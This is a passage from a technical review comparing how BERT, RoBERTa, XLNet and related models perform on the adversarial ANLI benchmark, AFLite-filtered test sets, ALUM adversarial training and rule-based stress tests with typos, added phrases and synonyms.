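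Two other workers, the verifiers, then labelled every hypothesis that had fooled the model. If only one of them agreed with the writer, a third worker decided. Nie and colleagues discarded examples on which the verifiers reached no agreement, and paid writers a bonus for each confirmed error. The development and test sets contain only confirmed errors. The training set also contains hypotheses that the model classified correctly, whose labels nobody checked.

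In one example from round 1, the premise describes a Mexican newspaper editor and mentions his assassination. The hypothesis says that another person "laid waste to" him. The correct label is entailment, but BERT predicted neutral, and the hypothesis's writer suspected that the model did not recognise the phrase.

There were three rounds, each with a stronger adversary model.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
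|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large, several copies | RoBERTa-Large, several copies |
| Its fine-tuning data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of the premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides, RTE |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,360 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
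| Confirmed errors per 100 hypotheses | 18.2 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset whose NLI version pairs each claim with a passage of evidence. The RoBERTa copies in rounds 2 and 3 differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. A randomly chosen copy responded to each attempt, which made it harder for writers to exploit the quirks of a single copy.

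The rounds also differ in content. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had an expert label all 3,200 development examples with the kinds of inference they require. Numerical reasoning, often about dates and ages, mattered in 41% of examples in round 1 but only 20% in round 3. Basic inferences, such as those involving negation or related words, rose from 31% to 50%. Numerical reasoning fell partly because the premises changed, since the opening lines of Wikipedia articles are full of dates. Training on round 1 may also have made the later adversary models better with numbers, so writers had to find other weaknesses. A model's ranking can therefore change between rounds for reasons other than which adversary the writers faced.

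### Scores by round

For the main comparison, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned each model on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. The table gives percentage accuracy on the ANLI test sets and the matched MNLI development set.

| Model | Objective | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | ANLI overall, as published | ANLI overall, recalculated | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MLM | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 86.0 |
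| XLNet | PLM | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa | MLM | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 91.0 |

XLNet trails RoBERTa by 6.2 points in round 1, which used BERT as the adversary model. It leads by 1.8 points in round 2 and 3.9 points in round 3, both of which used RoBERTa as the adversary model. On MNLI it trails by 1.4 points.

According to the published overall scores, XLNet is 1.4 points more accurate than RoBERTa on ANLI. But RoBERTa's overall score doesn't match its scores in the three rounds. Weighting each round by its number of test examples gives:

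(1,000 × 73.8 + 1,000 × 48.9 + 1,200 × 44.4) / 3,200 = 55.0

The latest version of the paper, from May 2020, still gives 53.7. The same calculation reproduces the overall scores of all ten other models in that table to within rounding. RoBERTa's three round scores also appear unchanged elsewhere in the paper and on the dataset's leaderboard, so the error is probably in the overall score. Replacing it with 55.0 shrinks XLNet's lead to 0.1 points, or about three of the 3,200 test examples.

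The correction also reduces RoBERTa's measured drop in accuracy from MNLI to ANLI. XLNet's accuracy falls by 34.5 points (38.5% of its MNLI score) and RoBERTa's by 36.0 points (39.6%). With the published ANLI score of 53.7, RoBERTa's relative drop would be 41.0%. These drops are only a rough guide, because ANLI has longer premises than MNLI and different subject matter.

Some of the gaps between the two models in individual rounds may be due to chance. If exactly one of the models were right on 30% of the examples, the gap in round 2 would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, roughly the size of the gap. The 3.9-point gap in round 3 would be about two and a half standard errors, and the 6.2-point gap in round 1 more than three. These estimates exclude the variation between fine-tuning runs.

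That variation appears considerable. Nie and colleagues later released new versions of the fine-tuned models, trained on the same four datasets. RoBERTa scored 73.6%, 49.3% and 45.5% in the three rounds, and XLNet scored 70.0%, 51.4% and 49.8%. XLNet still leads in rounds 2 and 3 and trails in round 1, but now by 3.6 points instead of 6.2. Its overall lead, recalculated in the same way, is 1.1 points. The reversal between rounds therefore looks fairly reliable, but the sizes of the gaps do not.

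The low scores in rounds 2 and 3 are also hard to interpret because RoBERTa did almost as well without the premises. When Nie and colleagues trained it on only the hypotheses from the same four datasets, it scored 49.7% in round 1, 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3. Access to the premises improved its accuracy by 24.1 points in round 1, but by only 2.6 points in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3.

This might mean that the ANLI training data are poor, so the team fine-tuned RoBERTa on ANLI alone and tested it on MNLI. It scored 86.3%, about the same as BERT fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI, which together are nearly six times as large. The team concluded that the training data are sound and the test sets are very hard. However, RoBERTa scored 46% from hypotheses alone, well above the 33% expected from guessing, so ANLI must contain artifacts of its own. XLNet's lead in the later rounds is small enough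 that it could come from using these artifacts better. Testing XLNet on hypotheses alone would help settle this, but the team ran that test only with RoBERTa.

These results date from 2019 and 2020. Much larger left-to-right models have since scored higher in the later rounds. Google's PaLM, for example, scored 60.6% in round 3, according to HyperAI's leaderboard of published scores, *natural language inference on anli test*.

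### The handicap of the adversary model

The BERT adversary scored zero in round 1 because every test example had fooled it. In rounds 2 and 3, each example had fooled only one of several RoBERTa copies, so a given copy could still get some right. Even so, the RoBERTa adversary scored only 19.3% in round 2 and 20.4% in round 3, far below chance. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the example writers had found weaknesses common to RoBERTa models.

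The models in the main comparison were also fine-tuned on training examples from each round, which helped a great deal. For example, RoBERTa's accuracy in round 2 rose from 19.3% to 44.3% once its fine-tuning data included that round's training set. But RoBERTa still started from the same pretrained parameters as the adversary model, so some of its handicap probably remained.

BERT's results show how large this handicap can be. After fine-tuning on SNLI, MNLI and the first two rounds, BERT scored 33.4% in round 3, while RoBERTa scored 20.4% with the same data plus FEVER. BERT was 13 points ahead, although it was nearly five points behind on MNLI. The difference can't be due to the objective, because both models use MLM.

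Much of that lead disappeared when both models were also fine-tuned on round 3, but RoBERTa did not fully regain its usual advantage. In the main comparison, RoBERTa beats BERT by 5.0 points on MNLI but by only 0.6 points in round 2 and 0.9 in round 3. If RoBERTa's handicap lowers its scores in these rounds by even four points, that is enough to explain why XLNet scores higher.

Comparing XLNet with BERT is fairer in rounds 2 and 3, since neither was the adversary model there. XLNet leads by 2.4 points in round 2 and 4.8 in round 3, an average of 3.7 points when weighted by test size. This is almost the same as its 3.6-point lead on MNLI, so XLNet shows little sign of robustness beyond its higher clean accuracy, even though it had far more pretraining text and compute than BERT. The comparison may slightly favour XLNet, because BERT has the same architecture and main objective as RoBERTa,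 and examples that fool RoBERTa may therefore be more likely to fool BERT too.

Round 1 is the fairest comparison of XLNet and RoBERTa, and RoBERTa scores higher on it. Writers in that round were trying to fool BERT, so any similarity between BERT and RoBERTa should have hurt RoBERTa, which makes its lead more convincing. However, about 90% of ANLI's training examples come from rounds 2 and 3, where writers targeted RoBERTa, so training on them may correct RoBERTa's weaknesses better than XLNet's.

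XLNet has no advantage over RoBERTa on the hard part of SNLI, which Gururangan and colleagues selected using fastText rather than a pretrained model. When Nie and colleagues tested their fully trained models on it, RoBERTa scored 84.7%, XLNet 83.5% and BERT 82.3%. The order is the same on the ordinary SNLI test set, but RoBERTa's lead over XLNet is smaller there, at 0.8 points instead of 1.2.

Among the later released versions, ALBERT matches or beats both RoBERTa and XLNet in every round. Like RoBERTa, ALBERT was pretrained by masking, but it was not used to collect the data.

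Williams, Thrush and Kiela looked at the probabilities that models assign to the correct label, which give more information than accuracy does. On the round 3 examples, the round 3 RoBERTa adversary gave the correct label an average probability of 20–25%, depending on the kind of inference. The round 2 RoBERTa adversary gave it 23–29%, although the round 3 writers had not been working against that model. The round 1 BERT adversary gave it 29–34%, despite having been trained on neither FEVER nor any ANLI data. The predictions of the two RoBERTa models had a correlation of 0.70. Examples that fool one fine-tuned RoBERTa therefore tend to fool another that was fine-tuned on different data.

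The same paper reports very poor results for XLNet. The model's predictions correlated strongly with those of three other models that did badly, including a compressed version of BERT, and hardly at all with the correct labels. These results conflict with the 55.1% that Nie and colleagues had obtained with the large XLNet and the same four training datasets. A problem in fine-tuning or in the order of the labels could produce this pattern of predictions. Until someone resolves the conflict, these XLNet results are a weak basis for comparing objectives.

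### Filtering with 18 different adversary models

ANLI involved only two kinds of adversary model, because paying people to write examples is expensive. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem automatically and on a larger scale. They used AFLite, an adversarial filtering algorithm, to remove from existing datasets the examples that were easy for a given model, so they could repeat the procedure with one adversary model after another.

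AFLite relies on many weak classifiers, which are small models that receive only the vectors computed by the adversary model. For MNLI, the procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune the adversary model on 10% of the training data. Use it to turn every other training example and every evaluation example into a vector.
2. Draw 50,000 of these training examples at random and train a weak classifier on their vectors. Let it predict the labels of the remaining training examples and of all evaluation examples. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
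3. Calculate a predictability score for each example, meaning the share of predictions for it that were correct.
4. Remove every evaluation example with a score of at least 0.75. From the training examples that reach this threshold, remove the 10,000 with the highest scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the remaining examples, and stop when fewer than 10,000 training examples reach the threshold.

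AFLite thus removes an evaluation example once 48 of the 64 classifiers label it correctly. The remaining examples have labels that are hard to predict from the adversary model's vectors. In the original AFLite, researchers filter a dataset before splitting it into training and test data. Phang and colleagues changed this so that no classifier trained on an evaluation example. They also set no limit on how many evaluation examples could be removed at once, and in most cases the first pass removed more than half.

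The team applied the filter to MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, using 18 pretrained models with about 18 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used each model once as the adversary, then evaluated all 18 on the resulting test. Twelve of the models were pretrained by masking, including BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and four by replaced-token detection. The other two were versions of BART, which is pretrained to restore text with missing passages and shuffled sentences. The 18 did not include XLNet or any left-to-right model, so the study provides evidence about the fairness of adversarial tests but does not directly compare masking with permutation.

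Filtering made the tests much harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the large DeBERTaV3. Stronger adversary models generally produced harder tests.

The rankings, however, depended heavily on which model was the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, a model could rank near the top on one filtered test and much lower on another, even when tests filtered with that same model were excluded. This may be because filtering makes the tests unreliable measures of ability, or because all models score between about 35% and 45% when the adversary is strong, so a few examples can change their order. On the common-sense tests, where scores stayed further above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

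Models also did disproportionately badly on test sets filtered with the same pretrained model. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full evaluation set with its rank on the set it had helped to filter. All but the weakest models, which had no room to fall, dropped several places, and none rose. The fine-tuned model being tested was separate from the one that supplied the vectors for filtering, so the disadvantage came from their common pretraining. RoBERTa was in a similar position in rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI.

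The filter also tended to select examples on which people disagree. Five workers labelled each evaluation example in MNLI, and on average 88.5% of them agreed with the final label. Among the examples that survived filtering with RoBERTa-Large, agreement was 75.4%, and with the large DeBERTaV3 it was 73.2%. Agreement cannot fall below 60%, since the datasets accept an example only if three of the five workers agree. Some of the surviving examples may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, so a model that disagrees with the label has not necessarily misunderstood the sentences.

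ANLI seems to have less of a problem here. Nie and colleagues report that verifiers agreed with the writer's label 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in the three rounds, compared with 85.8% for SNLI. The expert employed by Williams, Thrush and Kiela disagreed with the given label on only 2–3% of the development examples. But some labels that workers agreed on are still disputable. In one story from round 3, a man gives all the information he is comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both verifiers chose contradiction, since "some" usually suggests "not all". The model predicted entailment, which is correct in formal logic.

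In a separate analysis of ANLI, Phang and colleagues fine-tuned the 18 models on only SNLI and MNLI, without adversarial examples, and tested them on the ANLI development sets. In round 1, about half of the models performed no better than chance, while the stronger ones did clearly better. In rounds 2 and 3, nearly all models except the largest DeBERTa models performed at chance, and RoBERTa-Large performed markedly below chance.

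The scores that Nie and colleagues report for models fine-tuned on this data fit the same pattern. RoBERTa scored 25.4% in round 2 and 22.1% in round 3, and BERT scored 28.9% and 28.8%, all below what random guessing would achieve.

Human-written adversarial examples thus seem to be harder for all models and hardest for the adversary model. Phang and colleagues are more cautious about this result than about AFLite, because only two of their models had served as adversaries in such datasets. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge an adversarial dataset's difficulty by the adversary model's score. By that reasoning, RoBERTa's 44.4% in round 3 is weak evidence about masked language modelling in general.

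### Robustness gains without a new prediction task

A different training regime could also improve a masked model's ANLI score without replacing the masking objective. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, tried a method called ALUM. The model still predicts hidden words, but it must also make nearly the same predictions when small changes are added to its input vectors.

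These changes affect the token embeddings and leave the text as it is. With the input "The doctor was ____ by the actor", one training step works as follows:

1. The model predicts the hidden word from the ordinary embeddings.
2. A program adds a tiny amount of random noise to the embeddings, and the model predicts again.
3. The program adjusts the noise in the direction that increases the difference between the two predictions, while keeping it within a fixed limit.
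4. The model's parameters change so as to improve the prediction of the hidden word and to reduce the difference caused by the noise.

The loss has two corresponding parts:

ALUM loss = l(f(x), y) + α × max l(f(x + δ), f(x)), with the maximum over all δ within the limit

Here x stands for the embeddings, y for the hidden word, f for the model's prediction and δ for the noise. The function l measures the error or difference, and α, which is 10 during pretraining, sets the weight of the second part. In practice, the program takes only one step towards the maximum, because each further step would slow training.

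The second part compares the model's new prediction with its old one rather than with the original word. Many words would fit the gap in the example as well as "paid", so training the model to predict "paid" under any disturbance would make little sense. ALUM instead trains it to keep the same range of predictions it had before the disturbance. This adds a term to the loss, so in a sense it changes the objective, but the prediction task is still MLM.

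Liu, Cheng and colleagues pretrained three small BERT models on the same 13 GB of Wikipedia text. The first had the standard million training steps, the second had 1.6 million standard steps to allow for the extra time ALUM takes, and the third had a million steps, with ALUM used for the second half. They also continued pretraining the released RoBERTa-Large with ALUM for 100,000 steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on the ANLI test set and the matched MNLI development set. RoBERTa's ANLI scores are from Nie and colleagues, with the recalculated total.

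| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | ANLI overall | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, 1 million steps | 55.1 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 47.4 | 84.5 |
| BERT-Base, 1.6 million steps | 57.7 | 43.7 | 43.0 | 47.8 | 85.0 |
| BERT-Base with ALUM | 61.3 | 45.9 | 44.3 | 50.1 | 85.8 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 | 90.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large with ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 | 90.9 |

The BERT models can be compared directly because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same text for roughly the same time. ALUM beats the longer standard training by 2.3 points on ANLI and 0.8 points on MNLI. The larger gain on ANLI suggests that ALUM improves robustness and not only general quality, although the difference between the two gains is small.

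The paper claims much larger gains for RoBERTa, 7.3 points over the standard RoBERTa and 5.0 points over XLNet, but the comparison is unequal. Liu, Cheng and colleagues compared ALUM's 57.0% on the whole ANLI test set with scores of 49.7% for RoBERTa and 52.0% for XLNet, which Nie and colleagues published for only the part of the test set written by people whose work does not appear in the training data. On the whole test set, ALUM's gain is 2.0 points over RoBERTa (3.3 using RoBERTa's published score of 53.7%) and 1.9 points over XLNet.

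ALUM's effect on RoBERTa varies by round, much as XLNet's lead did. RoBERTa with ALUM scores 1.5 points lower than standard RoBERTa in round 1, but 3.2 points higher in round 2 and 4.0 points higher in round 3. Perhaps the noise made the model more robust to the kinds of example found in the later rounds. Or perhaps the additional pretraining moved its parameters away from those of the adversary model, which would remove some of the handicap. Testing these explanations would require the ANLI scores of a RoBERTa with the same amount of additional standard pretraining. The ALUM paper reports results for such a model only on MNLI, where it gained 0.1 points, and on a sentiment test.

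The BERT result has less of this problem because the comparison includes a standard model with similar training time. Its 2.3-point gain is a more reliable estimate of what ALUM can do, and it is larger than the gap between XLNet and RoBERTa, which is 0.1 points in the main comparison and 1.1 points for their later versions. A change within masked pretraining therefore made a bigger difference on ANLI than the choice between these two released models, whose objectives differ.

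Fine-tuning data made a far bigger difference. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on two training sets of equal size, one only from SNLI and MNLI and the other with about half of those examples replaced by ANLI data. On the ANLI development sets, the replacement raised accuracy from 45.1% to 72.6% in round 1, from 26.1% to 42.9% in round 2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% in round 3. Two models with different pretraining objectives are therefore comparable on ANLI only if they were fine-tuned on the same data.

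## BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet under typos, added phrases and synonyms

XLNet's ANLI scores are hard to interpret because RoBERTa was the adversary model in most of the rounds. Rule-based tests avoid this problem because a program alters ordinary examples in the same way for every model. Four studies have run such tests on released versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with mixed results for XLNet. It beats the two masked models on antonyms and changed word order, but in one study it is less robust to synonyms than a simple word-counting classifier.

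### The NLI stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first examined a sample of the errors made on matched MNLI by a recurrent network, an older kind of model that processes text one word at a time. Misleading word overlap accounted for 29% of these errors and strong negation words for 13%. The researchers then wrote programs that produce many examples of such difficulties.

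| Test | What the program does | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | Replaces a word with its opposite | I love the Cinderella story. | I hate the Cinderella story. |
| Numerical reasoning | Changes a number, adds "more than" or "less than", or both | Tim has 350 pounds of cement. | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement. |
| Word overlap | Adds a true phrase to the hypothesis | Then he ran. | He ran like an athlete and true is true. |
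| Negation | Adds a true phrase with "not" to the hypothesis | Then he ran. | He ran like an athlete and false is not true. |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | Then he ran and true is true and true is true … | He ran like an athlete. |
| Spelling errors | Swaps two letters, or replaces one with its neighbour on the keyboard | Then he ran. | He ran like an athleet. |

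The added phrases leave the original label unchanged, but the program assigns a new label to the antonym and number examples. It labels every antonym pair a contradiction, which is sometimes wrong. In a sample of 100 pairs, at least two of three annotators confirmed the label for 86%. For numerical reasoning, the figure was 91%.

### Stress-test scores

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo fine-tuned the large versions of the three models on MNLI and ran all six tests. The table gives percentage accuracy on the matched versions and includes the scores of the recurrent network that inspired the tests.

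| Model | Clean accuracy | Antonymy | Numerical reasoning | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| Recurrent network | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |

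XLNet leads RoBERTa by 10.8 points on antonyms and 6.7 points on word overlap, although its clean accuracy is slightly lower. The two models score within two points of each other on the other four tests.

A short phrase at the end of the hypothesis lowers accuracy far more than a long addition to the premise. When Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis once, XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20 points, but with five copies it nearly recovered, so length alone can't explain the drop. Perhaps a single copy resembles a further claim that the premise doesn't support, while five copies are easier to identify as padding.

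The drops on word overlap and negation may also be easy to repair. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019), a small number of extra training examples closed the gap on both tests but had little effect on spelling errors. If the same holds for these models, a difference between them on word overlap reflects their reaction to an unfamiliar phrase more than a lasting limit set by pretraining.

The scores also vary between fine-tuning runs. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned each model ten times on SNLI and MNLI with the same settings but different random seeds. The table shows mean accuracy and standard deviation for the large versions.

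| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched MNLI (clean) | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 90.0 ± 0.2 | 89.5 ± 0.2 |
| Antonymy | 72.3 ± 1.0 | 79.0 ± 1.9 | 84.3 ± 2.1 |
| Numerical reasoning | 49.6 ± 4.2 | 61.3 ± 5.3 | 62.1 ± 3.6 |
| Word overlap | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 63.1 ± 1.7 | 67.5 ± 2.4 |
| Negation | 62.3 ± 1.6 | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 60.5 ± 3.3 |
| Length mismatch | 84.2 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.2 | 87.3 ± 0.2 |
| Spelling errors | 79.3 ± 0.5 | 85.7 ± 0.2 | 84.3 ± 0.3 |

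Over multiple runs, XLNet's lead over RoBERTa on antonyms shrinks to 5.3 points, which is still almost six times the lead's standard error. Its 4.4-point lead on word overlap also looks too large to be due to chance. BERT had the lowest negation score of the three in the single runs but has the highest over multiple runs.

Among the smaller "base" versions, XLNet leads RoBERTa by only 1.9 points on antonyms and 0.3 on word overlap, and it trails by 12.5 on numerical reasoning. If permutation modelling directly caused XLNet's advantage, that advantage would probably be more consistent across both sizes.

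Zhou and colleagues also explain why rule-based tests are so unstable. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model classifies example i correctly and 0 otherwise. The variance of its accuracy on N examples is then:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The first part comes from each prediction separately, and the second from predictions that change together. The base version of BERT had a standard deviation of 3.76 points on numerical reasoning, but it would have been 0.33 if its predictions had been independent. Examples that come from the same rule resemble each other, so a small change in the model can flip many answers at once. A test with thousands of examples can therefore be much less precise than you would expect from its size.

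Ten fine-tuning runs don't capture all the variation, because every run starts from the same released copy of a model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) also repeated pretraining, changing only the random seed. Stress-test scores varied both between pretrained copies and between fine-tuning runs of the same copy. A second XLNet, pretrained the same way except for the seed, might therefore have a different lead on antonyms.

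### Typos and changed words in other tasks

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, tested the same three large models and ELMo, an earlier model built from recurrent networks that predict words in both directions. Their five tasks were:

- sorting questions by type
- judging the sentiment of film reviews
- finding names in news stories
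- rating how similar two sentences are
- matching questions with answers

None of these is an inference task. Sentence similarity comes closest because it also involves a pair of sentences, but similarity is symmetric, while entailment can hold in only one direction.

Moradi and Samwald altered only the test data. They applied seven types of character-level change, including inserting, deleting or swapping letters and using common misspellings. The seven types of word-level change include deleting or repeating a word, substituting synonyms, changing verb tense and reordering neighbouring words. The next table gives the average drop in points when each text has at most one change. The points measure accuracy, F1 (which combines precision and recall) or correlation, depending on the task.

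| Task | Change | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | Character | 15.8 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| | Word | 8.8 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Sentiment | Character | 17.4 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| | Word | 11.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Names | Character | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| | Word | 10.8 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| Similarity | Character | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
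| | Word | 10.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| Question answering | Character | 12.2 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| | Word | 8.8 | 10.1 | 7.9 | 7.5 |

The first change does most of the damage. Allowing up to four changes per text adds between 1.8 and 6.5 points to these drops.

Averaged over the five tasks, character-level changes lower the three models' scores by similar amounts, with drops of 13.5 points for BERT, 13.7 for XLNet and 14.3 for RoBERTa. Word-level changes lower XLNet's score by 9.2 points, BERT's by 9.9 and RoBERTa's by 10.5. XLNet's small advantage over BERT on word-level changes comes entirely from reordered words, which lower its score by 10.3 points on average, compared with 15.8 for each of the masked models, BERT and RoBERTa. Without reordering, the average word-level drop is 8.9 points for BERT, 9.1 for XLNet and 9.6 for RoBERTa.

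Moradi and Samwald suggest that permutation modelling helps XLNet handle changed word order. This is plausible, because XLNet learns to predict each word from many different subsets of its context. However, reordering can change a text's meaning. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge samples with deleted words, synonyms, negations or changed word order, and only 39% of the samples kept both their meaning and their original label. The researchers had checked the test examples with deleted words, synonyms or negations by hand, but not the reordered ones. A model may therefore score well on the reordered examples partly because it ignores word order. Ignoring word order does little harm when a model sorts questions by type, but in NLI a model has to distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor".

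### Synonyms in the training and test data

The least favourable result for XLNet comes from Salvatore, Finger and colleagues (2024), in *A resampling-based method to evaluate NLI models*. They argue that a model should draw the same conclusion from two sentences with the same meaning, and that it should be able to learn this from examples. Their "invariance under equivalence" (IE) test therefore also alters some of the training data.

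In their experiment, a program replaces nouns with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. It turns "woman" into "adult female", for instance, and "jean jacket" into "denim jacket". The test then works as follows:

1. Replace each training example with its altered version with probability ρ, and fine-tune the model on the result.
2. Classify every test example in its original and its altered form.
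3. Calculate the difference between the two accuracies, and divide it by its standard error to get a test statistic t.
4. Estimate how large t would be by chance. To do this, draw test examples at random with replacement, swap the original and altered results for about half of them, and recalculate t. Repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Carry out steps 1 to 4 five times. The model fails if any of the five p-values is below 0.01.

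The threshold is the usual 5% divided by five, which allows for the extra chances of a false alarm. The test statistic is:

t = (Ā − B̄) / (S / √n)

Ā is the accuracy on the original test data, and B̄ is the accuracy on the altered data. S is the standard deviation of the differences between the paired results, and n is the number of test examples.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT, and a large RoBERTa already fine-tuned on MNLI. They trained each on 50,000 examples from SNLI or MNLI, with seven values of ρ from 0 to 1. The models failed 69 of the 70 tests. The only pass was BERT's on SNLI, when all the training examples contained synonyms.

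Even a small effect could produce these failures. The MNLI test data contain about 19,600 examples, so if synonyms changed whether the model was right on 10% of them, a one-point difference in accuracy would be more than four standard errors. Some substitutions are also faulty. For example, the program turned a "light jean jacket" into a "visible light denim jacket" because it treated the adjective "light" as a noun.

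Since nearly every model fails, the IE test can't rank them. The claim that BERT and RoBERTa are "significantly more robust" than XLNet and ALBERT rests on a separate measure, the signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = mean accuracy / standard deviation of accuracy

Both quantities come from accuracy on the original test data, as the share of synonyms in the training data varies. The ratio therefore measures how steady that accuracy stays when a model trains on altered text. It doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses when the test data contains synonyms, which is what most people would mean by robustness to synonyms.

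The ratio also rewards consistency much more than accuracy. A hypothetical model with a mean accuracy of 85% and a standard deviation of 2 points has a ratio of 42.5, while one with 60% and 0.5 points has a ratio of 120. In the actual ranking, XLNet and ALBERT came below a classifier whose only input is which words occur in a text, although both were more accurate on average.

The word "significantly" also doesn't refer to a statistical test here. Salvatore and colleagues calculated p-values for the difference between each model's accuracy on original and altered data, but not for the differences between the models' signal-to-noise ratios. The standard deviation also includes ordinary variation between fine-tuning runs, so a few poor runs with only 50,000 training examples could give XLNet a low ratio regardless of how the synonyms affect it.

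Even if the ranking is accurate, it doesn't separate the models by pretraining objective. ALBERT was pretrained by masking, like BERT and RoBERTa, but it ranks near the bottom with XLNet.

Moradi and Samwald measured the effect of synonyms in the test data directly and found the opposite pattern. Averaged over their five tasks, synonyms lowered BERT's score by 20.2 points, RoBERTa's by 17.8 and XLNet's by 17.3. Their tasks and model sizes differ from those in the IE study. The two results also needn't conflict, because a model can handle synonyms well at test time and still vary a lot between training runs.

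### Explaining XLNet's uneven results

All four studies used released models, so none controlled for pretraining text, vocabulary, architecture or compute. Within each task, they gave the models the same labelled data. Only Zhou and colleagues report using the same fine-tuning settings for all three models, and they also ran the most repetitions. Moradi and Samwald ran each model five times and found no significant differences between runs. Aspillaga and colleagues used the settings recommended for each model and report a single score per test.

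Tokenisation probably matters for typos. One wrong letter can break a familiar word into several tokens that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. ELMo builds its word vectors from individual characters, and character-level changes lower its score by only 9.4 points on average. When Moradi and Samwald inserted a letter into the questions, ELMo classified them better than RoBERTa (80.4 against 79.2), although it was more than eight points behind on clean text. But ELMo also differs from the other models in architecture and objective, so this evidence is only suggestive.

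The kind of typo also affects how accurate the models are and which one does better. Aspillaga and colleagues also tested question answering on passages with every word corrupted. With two letters swapped in each word, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 46.1% of the time and XLNet 43.0%. With misspellings that real people had made, XLNet scored 57.4% and RoBERTa 54.9%. The researchers suggest that models handle natural misspellings better because some of them appeared in the pretraining data.

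**Pretraining data** could explain much of the difference between BERT and the other two models. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, spelling errors lowered BERT's score by 7.3 points, XLNet's by 5.2 and RoBERTa's by 4.4. BERT and RoBERTa are both masked models, yet they lost the most and the least, so the choice between masking and permutation can't be the main reason. XLNet and RoBERTa were both trained on far more text than BERT, including web text, and Moradi and Samwald attribute the two models' better results with synonyms to larger corpora.

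Aspillaga and colleagues overlooked this difference in training data when they interpreted XLNet's lead on antonyms. They wrote that BERT and XLNet had learned from the same books and Wikipedia text, and concluded that permutation modelling might explain the lead. Comparing XLNet with RoBERTa is more informative, because RoBERTa was trained on at least as much text and still scored lower.

The pretraining objective may still explain XLNet's lead, but every correct answer in this test is "contradiction", so a model that simply predicts contradiction more often will score higher. Breaking NLI also tests single-word replacements but uses all three labels, and there Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference between XLNet (97.6%) and RoBERTa (97.5%). Scores that high leave little room for a difference, but they give no sign that XLNet understands word meanings better.

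The pretraining objective is most likely to have affected robustness to changed word order. BERT and RoBERTa lost the same amount of performance on average despite their very different training data, and XLNet lost a third less. However, this difference could also come from how the models represent position. XLNet encodes the distance between two words, whereas BERT and RoBERTa give each position in the text its own vector. Running the same tests on the masked Transformer-XL that Yang and colleagues compared with XLNet would help to separate the two explanations.

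## Model size and the word-overlap shortcut

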